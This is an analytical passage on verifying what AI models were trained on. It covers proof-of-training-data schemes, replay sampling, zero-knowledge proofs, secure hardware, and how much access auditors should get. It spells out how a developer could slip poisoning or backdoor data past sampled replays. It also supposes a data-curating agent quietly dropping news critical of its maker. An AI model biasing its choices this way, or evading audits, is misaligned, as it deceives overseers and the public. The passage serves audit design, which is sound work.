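Withdrawn sources are harder to audit. If the owners of 0.1% of the 18.71 billion documents in Marin's catalog withdrew them, the auditor would have about 19 million fingerprints but no text to check them against. A dishonest developer could then hide an embarrassing file by claiming it had been withdrawn. The auditor can ask the original publisher for its list of removals and compare it with the developer's. A sealed copy held by a third party would solve the problem completely, but it would break the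 promise made to the people who opted out.

### The training process

A developer could train on one corpus and give auditors a complete, consistent manifest of another, and the files alone would not reveal the substitution. In March 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed having a verifier rerun selected parts of training. Later that year, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud defined the problem of proof of training data. The trainer must convince a verifier that a given model came from a given dataset, and a trainer who lies should fail with high probability.

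Their procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer computes a fingerprint H of each document and combines them into a random seed, s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r). The symbol ∘ means joining the fingerprints end to end, and r is a number the developer picks. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.
2. The developer saves checkpoints during training and gives them to the verifier, together with the data and code.
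3. The verifier measures how well each checkpoint has memorized the data it supposedly just saw. The measure is M(d, W) = (average loss of checkpoint W on held-out text) − (its loss on document d).
4. The verifier reruns suspicious stretches of training and compares the resulting parameters with the saved ones.

The seed prevents a developer from inventing a plausible dataset after training, because changing even one letter in one document reorders the whole corpus, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints. The third step works because models briefly overfit to text they have just read. Suppose a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.00 on held-out text and 2.95 on the documents listed for the latest stretch of training. The difference, M, is 0.05. For those documents, M should be close to its peak at this checkpoint and fade at later ones. If it peaks at a different checkpoint,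 the developer has probably misreported the order or the data.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter model and on published Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. Checking 1% of the data added about 1.3% to the training compute, not counting the reruns. The tests detected a developer joining two training runs together, faking checkpoints in between, or claiming more data than the model had seen.

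Choi and colleagues' method for verifying training data couldn't catch a modest amount of extra data added in a few places. The verifier doesn't know what the extra documents are, so it can't test whether the model memorized them, and only rerunning the right stretch of training reveals them. The researchers therefore say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

The procedure also assumes that the developer knows the data before training. An agent that changes the mixture halfway through a run breaks this assumption. Choi and colleagues' fix is to compute a new seed for each large batch of new data, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes.

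Later work has mostly tried to detect added data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a fingerprint of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the model's parameters before and after every update. They replay a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produces the declared change. On models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method almost always detected data that had been added, removed or swapped in the amounts that poisoning attacks need. For a 2-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, training took up to 19% longer. The same overhead would add about $650,000 to the $3.5 million estimated earlier for Marin's large run.

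Those attacks were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch. If a trainer cheats in k updates and the system replays each update with probability p, it misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, the chance of missing them all is 5% for 300 updates, 37% for 100 and 99% for one. At Marin's average document length, the 250 or so documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor would fit into one of the batches Choi and colleagues used. A backdoor from one update might not survive the rest of training, but a verifier worried about it would have to replay far more than 1% of updates.

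The system also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own machines and that the trainer supposedly can't forge. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. It's reasonable for a research leaderboard but much less so for a company or government with a lot to hide.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. According to Liu and Sharma, one such system needs a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, each update of a model with 23 billion parameters could take up to 38 minutes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that need no more computation for longer training runs, but they show only that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picked, not what data it trained on.

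Secure hardware might keep the data hidden more efficiently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that processors with a sealed area that can sign statements about what ran inside it could show that a run did not use a prohibited dataset. It also says the technique needs more research before regulators can rely on it on AI chips. *PAL\*M* (2026) is one attempt to build it for large generative models, using running fingerprints to track a dataset through processing and training.

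### Why the curator chose it

All these proofs start from a dataset that the curator has already chosen, so they can establish what the model was trained on but not why the curator chose it. Suppose an agent finds two policies with the same proxy score, one that keeps news stories critical of the company that built the agent and one that drops them, and it picks the second. The manifest would still be accurate, every replayed update would match, and a zero-knowledge proof would pass.

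*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that proves a fine-tuning run used only permitted examples and kept within declared quotas, without revealing the examples. A biased selection policy would still pass if it met the quotas.

An auditor can test the developer's stated reason for choosing a policy. If the reason is that the policy had the best score, the auditor can retrain proxies for it and its closest competitors. In AutoData, doing this for ten policies would cost about $13. If the winner really is better, the choice can be explained by its score. But often the gap will be within the noise, as it was for some of AutoData's best recipes. In that case the score can't explain why the agent picked one policy over the others, and a preference could have influenced the choice without leaving evidence.

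The developer could close most of this gap by committing, before the search, to treat all policies within the measured noise as equal and to choose among them with a random number that the agent can't influence. The agent could still bias which policies it proposes, so an auditor should also look for kinds of text that every proposal leaves out.

### How much access to give

The strongest reason for giving auditors more access is that developers make claims that others rely on. A company may say that it removed papers on biological weapons or that it didn't train on private messages. Tests of the finished model can only partly check the first claim and can hardly check the second. Choi and colleagues add that auditors who know the training data can target their tests better, for example by testing for hacking skills if the corpus contains code for exploits. The Knight Institute's *xAI v.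 Bonta* (2026) brief argues more broadly that large companies control the information about how these systems work and that transparency laws can break that control.

Trade secrecy is a serious objection to disclosing how data is curated. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data improved efficiency far more than better recipes did, so a rival would gain a lot from a good selection policy. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This argument is less convincing, because a list of sources reveals much less than the code that filters them. California also says xAI has not identified a specific secret that the state's law, AB 2013, would force it to publish. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) points out that xAI's claim covers personal data and copyrighted works it got from other people.

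A developer's need for secrecy is mostly a reason not to publish its records, and a much weaker reason to refuse an auditor who reads them on the developer's premises and publishes only conclusions. METR's review of Anthropic worked roughly this way, although the redactions mean readers have to trust METR on the evidence that mattered most.

People have a privacy interest in knowing whether a developer used their data, but a published corpus would expose any personal details the filters missed. Even a list of document fingerprints can reveal private information. Someone who suspects that a colleague wrote a particular post on a health forum could compute its fingerprint and look it up. Publishing a list of documents excluded for safety would be worse, since it would show the people the exclusion was meant to stop which documents to read.

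*OVIG* (2026) reruns randomly chosen stretches of training, which requires the developer to keep the data available for checking and offers no privacy if a dispute arises. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that keeps the data hidden. The developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. Auditors can then ask for computations on the data, such as how many pages are in Nigerian Pidgin, without seeing any pages. If it worked at the scale of a large corpus, ZkAudit would answer many of the questions the EU template leaves open.

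Cost is less of a barrier for large developers than it might seem, since replaying 1% of Marin's large run would take about $35,000 of compute. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the run, and Choi and colleagues suggest letting the developer do the rerun on its own machines while saving checkpoints more often. A 19% overhead would burden small projects much more, which is a reason to exempt them from continuous recording, though not from keeping a manifest.

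An open project avoids many of these disputes by publishing from the start. Choi and colleagues could test Pythia without asking anyone, because its developer, EleutherAI, publishes the exact order of the training data. The table compares such a project with a closed laboratory that discloses only what the law requires.

| What an auditor wants to do | Fully open project | Closed laboratory |
|---|---|---|
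| See the sources | Read the full catalog | Read broad categories |
| Find one document | Search the data, except for withdrawn files | Ask the company, which can decline |
| Rerun the selection | Run the published code on what remains of the pool | Needs a contract or a regulator's powers |
| Check that the run used the declared data | Possible if the project saved checkpoints and the data order | Possible on the same condition, but only from inside |
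| Find out why the curator chose it | Read the logs and retrain the rival policies | Rely on the company's account |

Anyone can audit an open project, but nobody has to, so a closed laboratory could get a closer inspection from a determined regulator. Besides the public summary, Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers to document how they obtained, selected and curated their data, and the AI Office can ask for this documentation. It doesn't require a list of every document. An auditor who wants a reliable list has to ask for it before the run starts, because nobody can reconstruct one afterward if the pool has changed and the vendor has replaced the model that judged the documents.
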